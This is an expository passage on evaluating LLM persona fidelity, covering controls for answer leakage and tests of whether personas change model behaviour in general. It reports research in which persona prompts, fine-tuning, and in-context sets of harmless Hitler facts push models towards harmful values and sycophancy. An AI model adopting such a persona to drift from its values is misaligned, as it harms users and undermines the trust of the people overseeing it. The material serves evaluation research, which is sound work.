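A judge that took off points for every stated trait would penalise some lifelike replies, because real people talk about themselves. Someone who turns down a friend's choice of restaurant may well say "I'm careful with money", because it's a polite way to refuse. In an early trial, PersonaChat's workers talked about their characters so much that the team had to tell them to ask their partners questions as well.

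This is a good reason not to ban such statements, but it doesn't justify unlimited credit for them. An evaluator could ask real people the same questions and count how often they name the trait. If one cautious person in ten mentions being cautious when discussing the restaurant, a persona that mentions it eight times in ten isn't a good imitation, even though each reply seems plausible by itself.

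It also helps to score what the persona says about itself separately from what it decides. Repeating the description is a correct answer when testing whether the persona can introduce itself accurately, but to test whether it behaves like a cautious person, the evaluator needs to know whether Nadia bought the share.

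## Which control experiments separate leakage from real use of the persona?

Separating leakage from real use of the persona takes several controls, because a high fidelity score has several possible causes and each control rules out only some of them. Hiding a character's name, pairing real items with fabricated ones, and asking open questions each test for one kind of leak. Five broader controls work for almost any fidelity test: giving the model no persona, giving it someone else's persona, planting the answers on purpose, closing one leakage route at a time, and making a harmless "sham" edit of the same size.

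### No persona

The simplest control is the empty persona. A persona that can't beat it has added nothing to accuracy.

A variant keeps only the demographics in the persona. Suchecki and Florès cite an analysis of the Twin-2K-500 twins in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. The score didn't rise with those 500 answers, so they can't have inflated it much, although leaks on some questions could have offset mistakes on others.

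The no-persona control is less useful when the model scores higher with the persona than without it, because the gain could come from either leaked answers or real use of the persona. It could also come from having any persona, because a model that plays a person may stop answering like a cautious assistant, and any person's past answers show it how people use the rating scale.

### A mismatched persona

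In this control, the model receives another person's data, but the evaluator still scores its answers against the original person. The prompt has about the same length and format as before, so those can't explain a difference in scores:

personal gain = score with the person's own record − score with another person's record.

The result depends heavily on who the other person is. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six tasks, such as predicting a user's product ratings and writing headlines in a user's style. The model received a few records of past behaviour, and the team measured how much these raised the log probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the user's real output, compared with no records. The last column shows the personal gain that each choice of control would suggest.

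| Records in the prompt | Gain over no records | Apparent personal gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | |
| Closely matched records from other users | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| The user's own, with the actions shuffled | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Records from random other users | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 0.036 |

About 70% of the gain looks personal when the control uses records from random users, but only about 40% does when those records closely resemble the user's own in subject, length and relevance to the task. Another person's reviews of similar products evidently give the model much of the help that the user's own reviews would.

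Even the 40% may not be typical. The comparison excluded about an eighth of the records because they had no good match. These may have been the most distinctive ones, so the figure could be too low. On the other hand, an ordinary profile would probably show a smaller personal gain, because the records came from a system trained to pick those that help more than a matched stranger's would.

For a survey test, matching each person with strangers on whatever counts as their public profile, such as age, sex, region and education, makes sense. The gap then shows what the private data add. Several strangers per person are better than one, because a single stranger may happen to be very similar to that person.

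Using the record of a very different person as the control causes the opposite problem, because it exaggerates the value of the right persona. Suppose a twin scores 0.70 with its own record, 0.62 with no persona and 0.50 with the record of someone from the other end of the political spectrum. The gap between the two records is 0.20, but 0.12 of that is because the wrong persona lowered the score, and the right one improved on the model's default by only 0.08.

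A mismatched-persona control, which gives the model another person's record, also can't separate leakage from real use. If the original record contains the person's answers to the test, swapping it removes those answers along with the person's background and values. The score would fall whichever of these the model had been using, so a large drop shows only that the score depends on that person's data.

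### Two people with the same public profile

*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the most extreme form of matching, "profile collision", in which two people have identical public profiles but different histories. In its example, two versions of a woman called Mara are both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years.

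If an evaluator asks whether Mara has ever lived in Japan, a model that has only the shared profile can't be reliably right about both women. He and Yu prove that for m people with the same profile, the model's average success on such questions is at most 1/m:

1. The profile and the question are the same for all m people, so the model receives the same prompt each time. The probability of any particular reply is therefore the same, whichever person the model is supposed to be.
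2. Let p₁ be the probability that the reply is valid for person 1, p₂ the probability that it is valid for person 2, and so on up to pₘ.
3. No reply is valid for more than one person, so these probabilities cover separate sets of replies and can't add up to more than 1: p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ ≤ 1. The sum is below 1 if some replies are valid for nobody.
4. The average success is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) ÷ m, which is therefore at most 1/m.

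For example, if the model says "yes" 70% of the time, says "no" 20% of the time and otherwise avoids the question, it succeeds 70% of the time for the Mara who lived in Kyoto and 20% of the time for the Mara who didn't. The average is 45%, which is under the 50% limit.

The theorem can help detect leakage. If a model supposedly sees only the profile but scores clearly above 1/m on average, its input may contain something that identifies the person it is playing, such as a user ID or a later entry in the profile. The evaluator should also check for scoring mistakes and for questions where the same reply is valid for both people. The limit doesn't apply to an ordinary survey, where both Maras may well give the same answer to most questions.

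He and Yu ran a pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in which ten questions met the conditions of the theorem. With only the profile, neither model gave a reply that fitted the right history and not the other one, so both scored 0%. With the history, supplied in six formats, the models scored between 87.5% and 100%. These percentages are very rough because the pilot covered only two pairs of people. The full benchmark is meant to have 25 pairs.

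The 0% result is also a weak test of the theorem, which allows up to 50%. Nearly all the profile-only replies fitted neither person, probably because a model can hardly guess something like a pet's name. The high scores with histories mostly show that the models can find a recorded fact in their context, and don't measure whether they could predict anything the history leaves out. He and Yu also corrected their automatic scorer after examining pilot outputs, and the correction changed 69 of 384 verdicts. They haven't yet done their planned check with human annotators.

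The same test measures facts revealed before their time, which He and Yu call temporal leakage. The evaluator sets a question at some date in the person's life and asks about something that happened later:

temporal leakage = replies that reveal the later event ÷ questions set before the event.

If Mara won a prize in 2021, for instance, she shouldn't mention it when the question is set in 2019. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every question, so the evaluator also asks the question in a setting after the event, when the model should answer it.

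The pilot had only two questions of this kind. The rate was 0% in every condition except one, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50% with a profile and general instructions. That prompt contained no history, so the model probably guessed or followed a hint in the question. Two of the formats included events from after the relevant date, and neither model revealed them. But two questions are far too few to show that the models reliably avoid such leaks, given how often GPT-4o revealed future events in the much larger test by Ahn and colleagues.

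### Planting the answers

A planted leak shows whether a test can detect leakage. The evaluator puts the correct answers in the context and reruns the test. If the score jumps, the test can detect at least a blatant leak. If it barely moves, getting the same score with and without some suspicious material is little evidence that the material leaks nothing.

In *PersonaTwin*, Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025) in effect ran this control on digital twins of more than 8,500 health survey respondents. Respondents had written a few sentences in answer to each of four questions, such as what makes them most anxious when they visit a doctor. In the "oracle" conditions, the model's context contained all four of the person's real replies, including the one it had to produce. In the main condition, it contained only the other three.

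One of the scores was ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share and equals 1 when the texts are identical.

| What the model received | Average word overlap | Range over the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and all four replies (oracle) | 0.235 | 0.201–0.256 |
| All four replies, no profile (oracle) | 0.229 | 0.197–0.249 |
| Profile and the other three replies | 0.223 | 0.193–0.243 |
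| Profile only | 0.188 | 0.164–0.206 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.178 | 0.157–0.194 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the fidelity of their twins is "on par with oracle settings". The scores are close, at 0.223 and 0.235, but neither is near the almost perfect upper limit that "oracle" suggests. A model that copied the reply from its context would have scored 1, so the twins did about as well as a model that had the right answer and didn't reproduce it.

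Chen and colleagues say that the persona information prevents verbatim copying, but it can't be the main reason the models didn't copy, because word overlap was slightly lower when the model had the replies and no profile. Perhaps the models treated the earlier replies as background and generated something new. Planting the exact answer raised the score by only 0.012, so this test would almost certainly miss a subtler leak.

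Scores based on meaning don't necessarily solve the problem. On one of them, GPT-4o scored between 0.937 and 0.962 with no information about the person, and between 0.952 and 0.970 with the profile and all four replies. Another measure responded more. The team trained a small model on the generated replies and correlated its predictions with the real values. For GPT-4o's replies, the correlation was 0.03 with no information, 0.12 with the profile, 0.27 with the other three replies added and 0.32 in the full oracle condition, compared with 0.41 for people's own replies. On this measure, the twins carried some information about the person, most of which came from the person's other replies.

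A planted leak works best in a fixed-choice test, with each answer stated plainly next to its question. The evaluator should also plant weaker leaks, since real ones are rarely so obvious. If planting every answer raises the score from 0.70 to 0.97, planting one answer in ten should raise it by about 0.027. If the test can't detect an increase that small, a real leak of the same size could go unnoticed.

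### Closing a route and making a sham edit

To close a route, the evaluator might delete the past answers that an overlap audit flagged, but this also shortens the record and may make the text harder to follow. A sham edit estimates this side effect by deleting the same amount of similar material that has no bearing on the test:

leakage through the route = score after the sham edit − score after closing the route.

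*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) used this design for question answering. The model received several passages, one of which it needed for the answer. When the team removed that passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 77.6 points. When they removed another passage of similar length, the share rose by 4.0 points (95% interval: −1.1 to +9.0). The large loss therefore came from the missing information, not from shortening the input. The 77.6-point fall isn't typical, because the team had chosen 64 questions for which the needed passage had already made the difference in earlier runs.

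The sham edit has to match the real edit in length because length alone can change how a model processes a prompt. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, added worked examples to the prompts of 12 models and measured how far their internal states moved. Replacing the examples with random text of the same length produced 11% to 79% of that movement, depending on the model. These internal changes may not affect the models' answers.

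As Ovcharov points out, random text also differs from real text in more than length. A sham edit to a persona should therefore leave a normal-looking record, for instance by deleting the person's answers to unrelated questions. Random cuts are a poor substitute because they may also remove the relevant answers. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) found that such cuts mix any small benefit of removing distractions with the very large harm of removing the answer.

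Even a well-controlled deletion can understate a leak, because the rest of the record may contain the same information. Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of the questions and answers from each of their interviews, and the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With the shortened interviews, the twins kept 74% of their lead in accuracy over demographics alone. So if deleting a few flagged answers changes nothing, those answers may not have mattered, or the model may have drawn on the same information elsewhere in the record.

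### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests twins of 200 people on 50 fixed-choice questions. Each twin's record contains 300 past answers, 30 of which overlap closely with the test. All the figures are invented.

| Context | Score |
|---|---|
| The person's own record | 0.70 |
| Own record without 30 unrelated answers (sham edit) | 0.69 |
| Own record without the 30 overlapping answers | 0.63 |
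| A matched stranger's record | 0.57 |
| Own record with the test answers planted | 0.97 |

The planted answers raise the score by 0.27, so this test can register a leak. The personal gain is 0.70 − 0.57, or 0.13, and the two edits divide it into three parts:

- shorter record: 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01
- overlapping answers: 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06
- remaining gain: 0.63 − 0.57 = 0.06

Without the sham edit, the evaluator would have attributed 0.07 to the overlap instead of 0.06. Whether that 0.06 is leakage depends on what information the evaluation permits. If the claim covers unfamiliar topics, only the remaining 0.06 supports it.

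That remainder may include leaks that the audit missed, so it is best to treat it as an upper limit on real use of the persona, at least on this test. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the stranger's record still contains the stranger's own answers to the 30 overlapping questions, and copying them will often produce the wrong answer for the person being scored. The evaluator can check this by deleting those answers too. If the mismatched score then rises from 0.57 to 0.59, the remaining gain falls from 0.06 to 0.04.

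### Putting an interval on the differences

Another sample of people or questions would give slightly different scores. The bootstrap estimates how much the differences could vary by resampling the data many times:

1. Draw 200 people at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 50 questions in the same way, and use the same draw for everyone.
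3. For each person and question drawn, take the results from all five conditions, then recalculate the scores and the differences between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each difference is its interval.

Each draw should include all of a person's answers, because those answers are related. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) draws people this way, and keeps the same respondents in both conditions when comparing results from one dataset. Drawing questions as well accounts for the chance that the test happened to contain unusually easy ones.

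Everyone should get the same drawn questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) distinguishes this "crossed" method from a nested one, which draws a separate set of cases within each group. A persona test that used the nested method would count a question that was easy for everybody as 200 independent chance results, and the interval would probably be too narrow. For profile collisions, He and Yu plan to resample whole pairs, because the two people in a pair belong together.

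Keeping the conditions together also makes the intervals much narrower. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.02, and the errors in two scores have a correlation of 0.9 because the same people and questions are difficult in both conditions. Then

standard error of the difference = √(0.02² + 0.02² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 0.009.

The 0.06 for overlap would have a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.08. If the evaluator wrongly treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would be 0.028 and the interval would be from almost zero to about 0.12. The 0.01 for the shorter record would have an interval of about −0.01 to 0.03, so it may be due entirely to chance.

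Testing several differences makes a false alarm more likely. *LLMs as survey respondents* deals with this by using wider intervals, such as 98.3% for three comparisons.

### Why the routes may not add up

An evaluator who closes several routes separately can add up the effects to get the total leakage only if each route has the same effect whether or not the others are open. In the invented examples below, A and B are two routes into the same test.

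| Routes open | Example 1: either is enough | Example 2: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only B | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Only A | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Neither | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In the first example, the record might state a person's view of gun permits in two places. Removing either statement lowers the score by only 0.01, because the other still gives the view. These separate effects add up to 0.02, but removing both statements lowers the score by 0.08.

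In the second, the record might contain the coded answer "Q17: 3" in one place and a list explaining the codes in another. Neither is useful without the other, so closing either one removes the full 0.08. The separate effects add up to 0.16, twice the real total.

The safest figure is therefore the difference between the scores with all routes open and all routes closed. To divide it among the routes, the evaluator can test every combination and average each route's effect over all the orders in which the routes could be closed. These averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the total difference. But they give each route 0.04 in both examples, which hides whether the routes duplicate or depend on each other, so the scores for the combinations are worth publishing too. The number of combinations rises from 4 with two routes to 32 with five. Closing every route and then reopening one at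 a time takes fewer tests, and would reveal the duplicate routes in the first example.

### A procedure

Most evaluators won't be able to run every possible control. The following order puts the steps that could make the rest pointless first:

1. Write down the claim and the permitted information before running anything.
2. Search the context for routes outside the permitted set and list them.
3. Plant the answers, first in full and then for a small share of the questions. If the score hardly moves, change the question format or the scoring before continuing.
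4. Run the test with no persona, then with several matched strangers for each person.
5. Close all the listed routes together, and make a sham edit of the same size to another copy of the record.
6. Make the same deletions in the strangers' records.
7. If the total leakage is large enough to matter, close or reopen the routes one at a time, with a sham edit for each deletion.
8. Calculate the differences, with intervals from resampling people and questions.

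A paper that gives a persona fidelity score should report:

- the claim and the permitted information
- the score in every condition, including no persona
- how the evaluator chose the strangers
- what each edit removed, and what its sham edit removed
- the intervals on the differences, and what the evaluator resampled
- the smallest planted leak that the test could detect

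## How can one tell that a persona has changed the model's behaviour in general?

A persona can pass every leakage check and still change only what the model says about itself. Suppose an evaluator gives the model a description of Nadia's job, upbringing and friends that doesn't mention money, then asks whether she is cautious. The model infers that she is, and the real Nadia agrees, so the answer was right without being leaked. But if the model then plays a card game as Nadia and bets exactly as it would with no persona, the description has changed only its answers about her.

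Leakage controls can't detect this, because they only remove wrong explanations for a high score. Showing that the persona changed the model in general takes positive evidence, of which there are three main kinds:

- **Transfer:** the persona affects answers on matters the context doesn't mention.
- **Fitting variation:** the persona behaves differently in different situations, in ways that suit the person.
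- **Internal states:** the persona puts the model into a state that affects its answers.

Transfer, variation with the situation, and internal state can each mislead when used alone as evidence. A famous name can produce transfer from stored knowledge, a stereotype can also vary with the situation, and a model can have an internal state that has little effect on its behaviour.

### Four Voldemorts

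Berczi and colleagues designed Personascope to measure identity and behaviour separately. They gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona in four ways: a two-sentence system prompt (a standing instruction), 32 biographical examples in the context, fine-tuning, and "gated" fine-tuning, which ties the persona to a pair of tags in the prompt.

GPT-4.1 judged each version's responses to 30 test items. The identity score combines five measures, including whether the model introduces itself as the persona and whether it stays in role when asked to step out of it. The "value drift" score combines six, including how the model responds to harmful requests and what it says it would do as ruler of the world. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

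| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Identity | Value drift | Value drift, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Gated fine-tuning, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

All four call themselves Voldemort, but their value drift ranges from almost nothing to 0.64. The ranking hardly changed when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. These four rows use 32 samples per item instead of the usual eight.

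The system prompt doesn't mention journalists or poison gas, so its effect on answers about those subjects is transfer. But it does tell the model to answer everything in character. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort", the identity score was still 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. Value drift was between 0.56 and 0.66 with wordings that kept an instruction to stay in character. Most of the drift therefore depended on an explicit request to act the part. The model also learned Voldemort's values in training, so the result is little evidence of whether it could work out the values of someone it hadn't learned about.

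Value drift measures only movement towards harm. The benign Curie persona had a high identity score and almost no drift, but it might still have changed the model in many harmless ways that the panel didn't measure. For ordinary personas, it would be more useful to measure whether the model's answers moved towards those of the person it was meant to imitate.

The results also depend heavily on the model. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached an identity score of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.35. Claude rarely refused the identity questions and usually kept answering as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training makes Claude resist personas.

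A model can adopt a persona's name and still refuse harmful requests. In a test of Thor, a persona that had appeared by itself in models at the UK's AI Security Institute, the model named itself Thor in all eight samples but refused all 40 overtly harmful requests. No configuration showed changed values without a change of identity, though this may be partly because some of the drift measures count only replies given in the persona's voice.

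### A persona built from harmless facts

In an earlier post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested transfer without naming the character or telling the model to play him. They put question-and-answer pairs about Hitler's life into the context, using facts that were each harmless alone, such as his birth in Austria near the German border. In separate conversations with the same facts, they asked five questions about identity and five on unrelated subjects, such as gender roles and guests for a dinner party. They repeated each question 20 times for each number of facts, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

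Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time with about six facts. Its alignment score, which measures from 0 to 100 how well its replies on the unrelated subjects match those of a harmless assistant, fell from about 92 to about 53 within the first ten facts. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. On a broader set of 38 questions, including daily life and science, Llama's score fell from 91 to 74.

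There is some overlap between the facts and the identity test, since one fact gives the region of his birth and one question asks for the town. The alignment result is much harder to explain by copying, because no fact about his birthplace or favourite music contains an opinion on gender roles.

The number of facts matters in an uneven way. Berczi and colleagues fit the results with a model in which each fact adds to the log odds that the character, and not the usual assistant, is answering. In its simplest form,

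log odds of the persona = s × (number of facts − 6),

where s is the weight of one fact. If s is 1, a figure chosen for illustration, the probability is 12% with four facts, 50% with six and 88% with eight. An evaluator who tried only three facts might conclude that the context had no effect, when a few more would have changed most of the answers.

The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that it needs a coherent character who is well represented in the training data. If so, the model uses the facts to identify that character, then answers from what it learned about him in training. Twenty facts about a private person wouldn't match anyone in that data. The experiment shows that a context can change answers on matters it doesn't mention, but not that those answers would be accurate for someone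 absent from the training data.

The persona can also depend on the format of the question. When the team put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed in untagged replies from an ordinary assistant, Llama identified as Hitler nearly every time the question had tags and stayed closer to the assistant without them. Tagging the assistant's replies instead reversed the pattern. A persona that seems general in one format may therefore be missing in another.

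When a reader tried to repeat part of the experiment, Llama's output included a comment that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. One of the team agreed that personas induced this way are "largely role-play", which is a good reason not to say that the model believes it is Hitler. But models are usually meant to role-play in a fidelity test anyway, and role-play that extends to questions about gender roles and dinner guests is still a broad change in how the model responds.

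### Saying and doing

So far, the evidence of transfer comes mainly from what models say when asked for views or advice. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire answers with choices in tasks. They gave 12 models a persona that was either agreeable or good at self-regulation, using trait keywords in three styles of prompt. Models with the agreeable persona were tested for sycophancy. They answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and were scored on how often they changed their answer to agree with the user. Models with the self-regulation persona played a gambling game in which they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over.

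The team then used a regression to predict from the results whether the persona had been switched on. A coefficient of β means that a rise of one standard deviation in a measure multiplies the odds that the persona was on by e^β. β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness in one prompt style, which multiplies the odds by about 52, and 0.03 for sycophancy, which multiplies them by 1.03.

| Persona | β for the matching self-report | β for the task |
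|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Good self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent, but it was statistically significant in at least one prompt style. The persona prompts contain trait words, so overlap with the questionnaire's wording could also explain some of the gap.

Wigler and colleagues reply that these one-sentence personas had too little detail, and that even in people, personality only weakly predicts behaviour in such tasks, with correlations of about 0.10 to 0.20. The second point is a good one, because if agreeable people are only slightly more likely to give way on a moral dilemma, a perfect imitation would barely change the score.

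The first point is weaker, because their own much longer prompts produced life stories, which are again self-descriptions, and they didn't test those personas on tasks. The two-sentence Voldemort prompt also shows that a short prompt can have a large effect. More detail doesn't always help, either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that the elaborate personas in two large collections were less distinct inside the model than personas with only two attributes.

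In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced broad traits with questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. Across 11 models and three tasks (risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about confidence), the Big Five predicted almost none of the models' behaviour, while the task-specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour when they were in the same conversation as the task.

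In separate conversations, the correlation between self-report and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Just two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall, so most of the agreement for the others probably came from having their earlier answers in context. The team then tried 30 varied character descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model and task combinations, but no model gained a link between self-report and behaviour that it had lacked.

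This is fairly strong evidence against using a stable self-description as a sign of general change. However, the descriptions weren't written with these tasks in mind, and many people's biographies would be little help in predicting how they play cards. The gap also appears outside games. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found poor agreement between eight open models' questionnaire profiles and the profiles implied by the replies they were likely to give users.

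In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) changed a model's choices by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. For each Big Five trait, they collected 500 pairs of reactions, each pair containing one high-trait and one low-trait reaction to the same situation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into many separate features, to find features that were active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other. They then added or subtracted one feature per trait while an 8-billion-parameter model gave advice in new situations and chose among options. The table shows the share of choices that were high in the trait.

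| Trait | No change | Feature added | Feature subtracted | Persona prompt, high | Persona prompt, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.397 | 0.572 | 0.215 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.102 | 0.221 | 0.126 |
| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.616 | 0.403 |

The neurotic persona prompt barely raised the model's neurotic choices, while the feature doubled them. For openness, the prompt worked much better than the feature. The same features also changed the results of a separate test of social skills. For example, increasing extraversion improved expressive skill but hurt attention to detail. Zhang and colleagues point out that such trade-offs match research on people, though some matches would occur by chance with so many skills and published findings to compare.

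The study covers only one small model, and the team selected features partly because changing them visibly altered the model's replies. Still, it shows that a state inside a model can shift its choices in many situations without any persona text, though not that an ordinary persona prompt produces that state.

### The same person in different situations

A general change shouldn't mean the same behaviour everywhere. An outgoing man may be silent at a funeral, and a persona that tells jokes there is a poor imitation of him. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, measured this with data on 1,667 Reddit users, each with personality scores for three posts in different forums. Their first measure is

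between-person share = variation from stable differences between people ÷ all variation.

If Nadia scores 4 for caution in every situation and Marta always scores 2, the share is 100%. If both their scores vary between 2 and 4 and have the same average, the share is 0%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then simulated the users in three ways. The first gave it a fixed description of each person, and the second also named the situation. The third used no fixed trait. Instead, software chose an "identity state" for the model to play based on the person and the situation, much as someone might act as a parent at home and an employee at work. The table's last column shows the correlation with the real person's individual reactions.

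| Source | Between-person share | Individual signal |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1.3% | |
| Fixed persona | 90.9% | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona, situation named | 79.9% | 0.025 |
| Changing states | 28.5% | 0.004 |

The fixed personas behave far too similarly across situations, and the changing states come closer to the real users on all five traits. But the 28.5% average makes the result look better than it is, because it includes an estimate of −24.8% for neuroticism (the correction for noise can push an estimate below zero). The other four traits average about 42%.

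The real users' 1.3% also needs some caution, because a personality score from one Reddit post is noisy and the noise counts as variation within the person. The simulated people's direct ratings are probably less noisy, so some of the difference between 1% and 91% may come from the measurement, although it's hard to believe that all of it does.

The individual signal is a stricter test. Suppose Nadia's average rating of advertisements is 3, and one advertisement scores 0.5 above the average advertisement. Her expected rating is 3.5, but she gives it 4.5, which is 1 point more. If cautious people like Nadia typically give this advertisement an extra 0.6, the remaining 0.4 is her own reaction. Harry and Feng compared the simulated reactions with this remainder and found almost no correlation in any of the three systems. Their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more,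 so it can't show which system was best.

They also prove that a fixed persona can't capture this part under two assumptions:

1. The output of a fixed-persona system depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise.
2. Assume that the persona contains no information about the person's individual reaction beyond their general type and demographics, and that the situation contains none either.
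3. The output is then unrelated to the individual reaction, so their covariance is zero, however capable the model is.

The reasoning is similar to that behind the limit for two people with the same public profile. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the second step, which is plausible for a persona made from a few demographic facts. That step can fail for a digital twin built from someone's behaviour in many situations, as Harry and Feng acknowledge. The proof therefore allows for good twins, but it shows that a model needs information about the individual to reproduce individual reactions, and that a longer description of the person's type won't supply it.

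A second result allows for small amounts of such information:

size of the covariance ≤ 4M² × √((ε₁ + ε₂) ÷ 2).

Here M is the largest possible reaction, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much the persona and the situation reveal about it. The limit rises gradually but is loose. The covariance can never exceed M², so the limit adds no constraint once ε₁ + ε₂ reaches 0.125. Even a total of 0.005 allows a covariance of a fifth of M².

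A second test shows that variation can easily seem to fit a persona by accident. A published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States found that reactions to one type of clinical-trial advertisement depended on trust in the healthcare system. Harry and Feng checked whether simulated people's reactions differed in the same direction on six comparisons, where guessing would get three right on average. The fixed persona got five right, but none after one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme. The changing-state design got two right.

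When the team switched the model's identity state to that of a medical sceptic, ratings fell by between 1.2 and 2.4 points on a five-point scale. The model could evidently act out a state it was given, so the harder problem was choosing the right one for each person and situation. An evaluator who wants to claim that the variation is fitting should also repeat the test with several wordings, because a result that reverses when one sentence changes is very weak evidence about the persona.

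### Looking inside the model

Finding a persona in the model's internal activity isn't enough to establish that it has changed the model's behaviour in general. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows why. Robbani compared how much 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, differ in real American surveys with how much they differ inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. At the best locations in the model, the correlation was as high as 0.63, after correcting for the fact that those locations were chosen for their high correlation. The model's internal representation of the groups was therefore fairly accurate.

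The model hardly used this map in its answers. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the predictions moved towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004, just over 1% of the total error of about 0.37. In a version trained to follow instructions, the figure was 3.9%.

Robbani also tried activation patching, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model with one group's identity in the prompt and record its internal activity at a chosen place.
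2. Run it with another group's identity and overwrite the activity there with the recording.
3. See whether the answers move towards those of the first group.

Of the six kinds of group, only those defined by race and political ideology showed an effect that survived correction for multiple tests. Their map was among the least accurate, at 0.30. Groups defined by age and party had the most accurate map, at 0.63, but only a suggestive effect. With only six kinds of group and 12 pairs of groups in each, the study provides little evidence about how accuracy and use are related in general, and newer models may behave differently. But it shows that being able to read a persona from a model's activity doesn't prove that the persona affects the answers.

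Anthropic's work on persona vectors provides evidence of general changes in behaviour for broad traits. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and Han and colleagues note that developers can switch these vectors on and off while the model is running. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) goes further and hypothesises that they shape behaviour in most or all contexts.

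A more direct test for a particular persona would move its internal state into a run without the persona text. The evaluator would run the model with and without Marta's description and record the difference in its internal activity. They would then remove the description, add the recorded difference and ask new questions. If the answers moved towards Marta's on subjects the description never mentioned, and a matched stranger's state didn't have the same effect, the model would have an internal state that shifts its answers towards Marta's even when there is no description to look up phrases in.

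Even this wouldn't completely rule out copying. The sentence about Marta rarely turning down a request also affects the model's activity, and a full recording could carry its content into the new run. Removing any sentences that overlap with the test before recording would help. Another option is to add only a single direction at a fixed strength, which can't hold separate answers to 60 questions.

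In PERSONA, Feng, Zhao and colleagues came close to this test for general traits by adding activity recorded under trait prompts. Zhang and colleagues also worked without a persona prompt, but they derived their features from comparisons of written reactions rather than from a persona run. Robbani moved activity only between prompts that each contained an identity. None of these studies ran the experiment most worth doing for digital twins, which is to move the state produced by a real individual's record into a run without that record, then compare the answers with that individual's.

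### Do copying and inference differ only in degree?

One could object that there is no real boundary between copying a persona description and inferring behaviour from it. A model processes the word "talkative" in the same way whether the next question is about talking, parties or sharing a table with strangers on a train. The answer about talking looks like copying and the answer about the train looks like inference, but each answer is only a little further from the description than the one before.

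*Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did, and that the persona effects that persisted when the story changed came from descriptions whose words map onto actions. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) avoids instructions such as "always read before talking" because they would make transfer between stories trivial. Its personas describe personality instead, but even these descriptions imply some actions more directly than others.

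It is often impossible to tell whether a single answer was copied from the description or inferred from it, but the distinction can still be useful across a whole test. A simple program that finds the closest sentence in the description and repeats its answer would do well on questions close to the description and fail on distant ones. It couldn't derive views on gender roles from facts about Hitler's birthplace and taste in music, and it couldn't answer at all if the persona came from an added feature with no text.

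An evaluator can measure how quickly the persona's effect fades as the questions get further from the description. The figures in this invented example are gains in accuracy over a matched stranger's description.

| Relation to the description | Mostly copying | Broad change | 
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Answer implied | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same topic, not implied | 0.01 | 0.15 |
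| Different topic | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Someone should sort the questions before seeing any results. The evaluation should also score accuracy as well as the size of the change, because a stereotype can affect the answers on every topic and be wrong about most of them.

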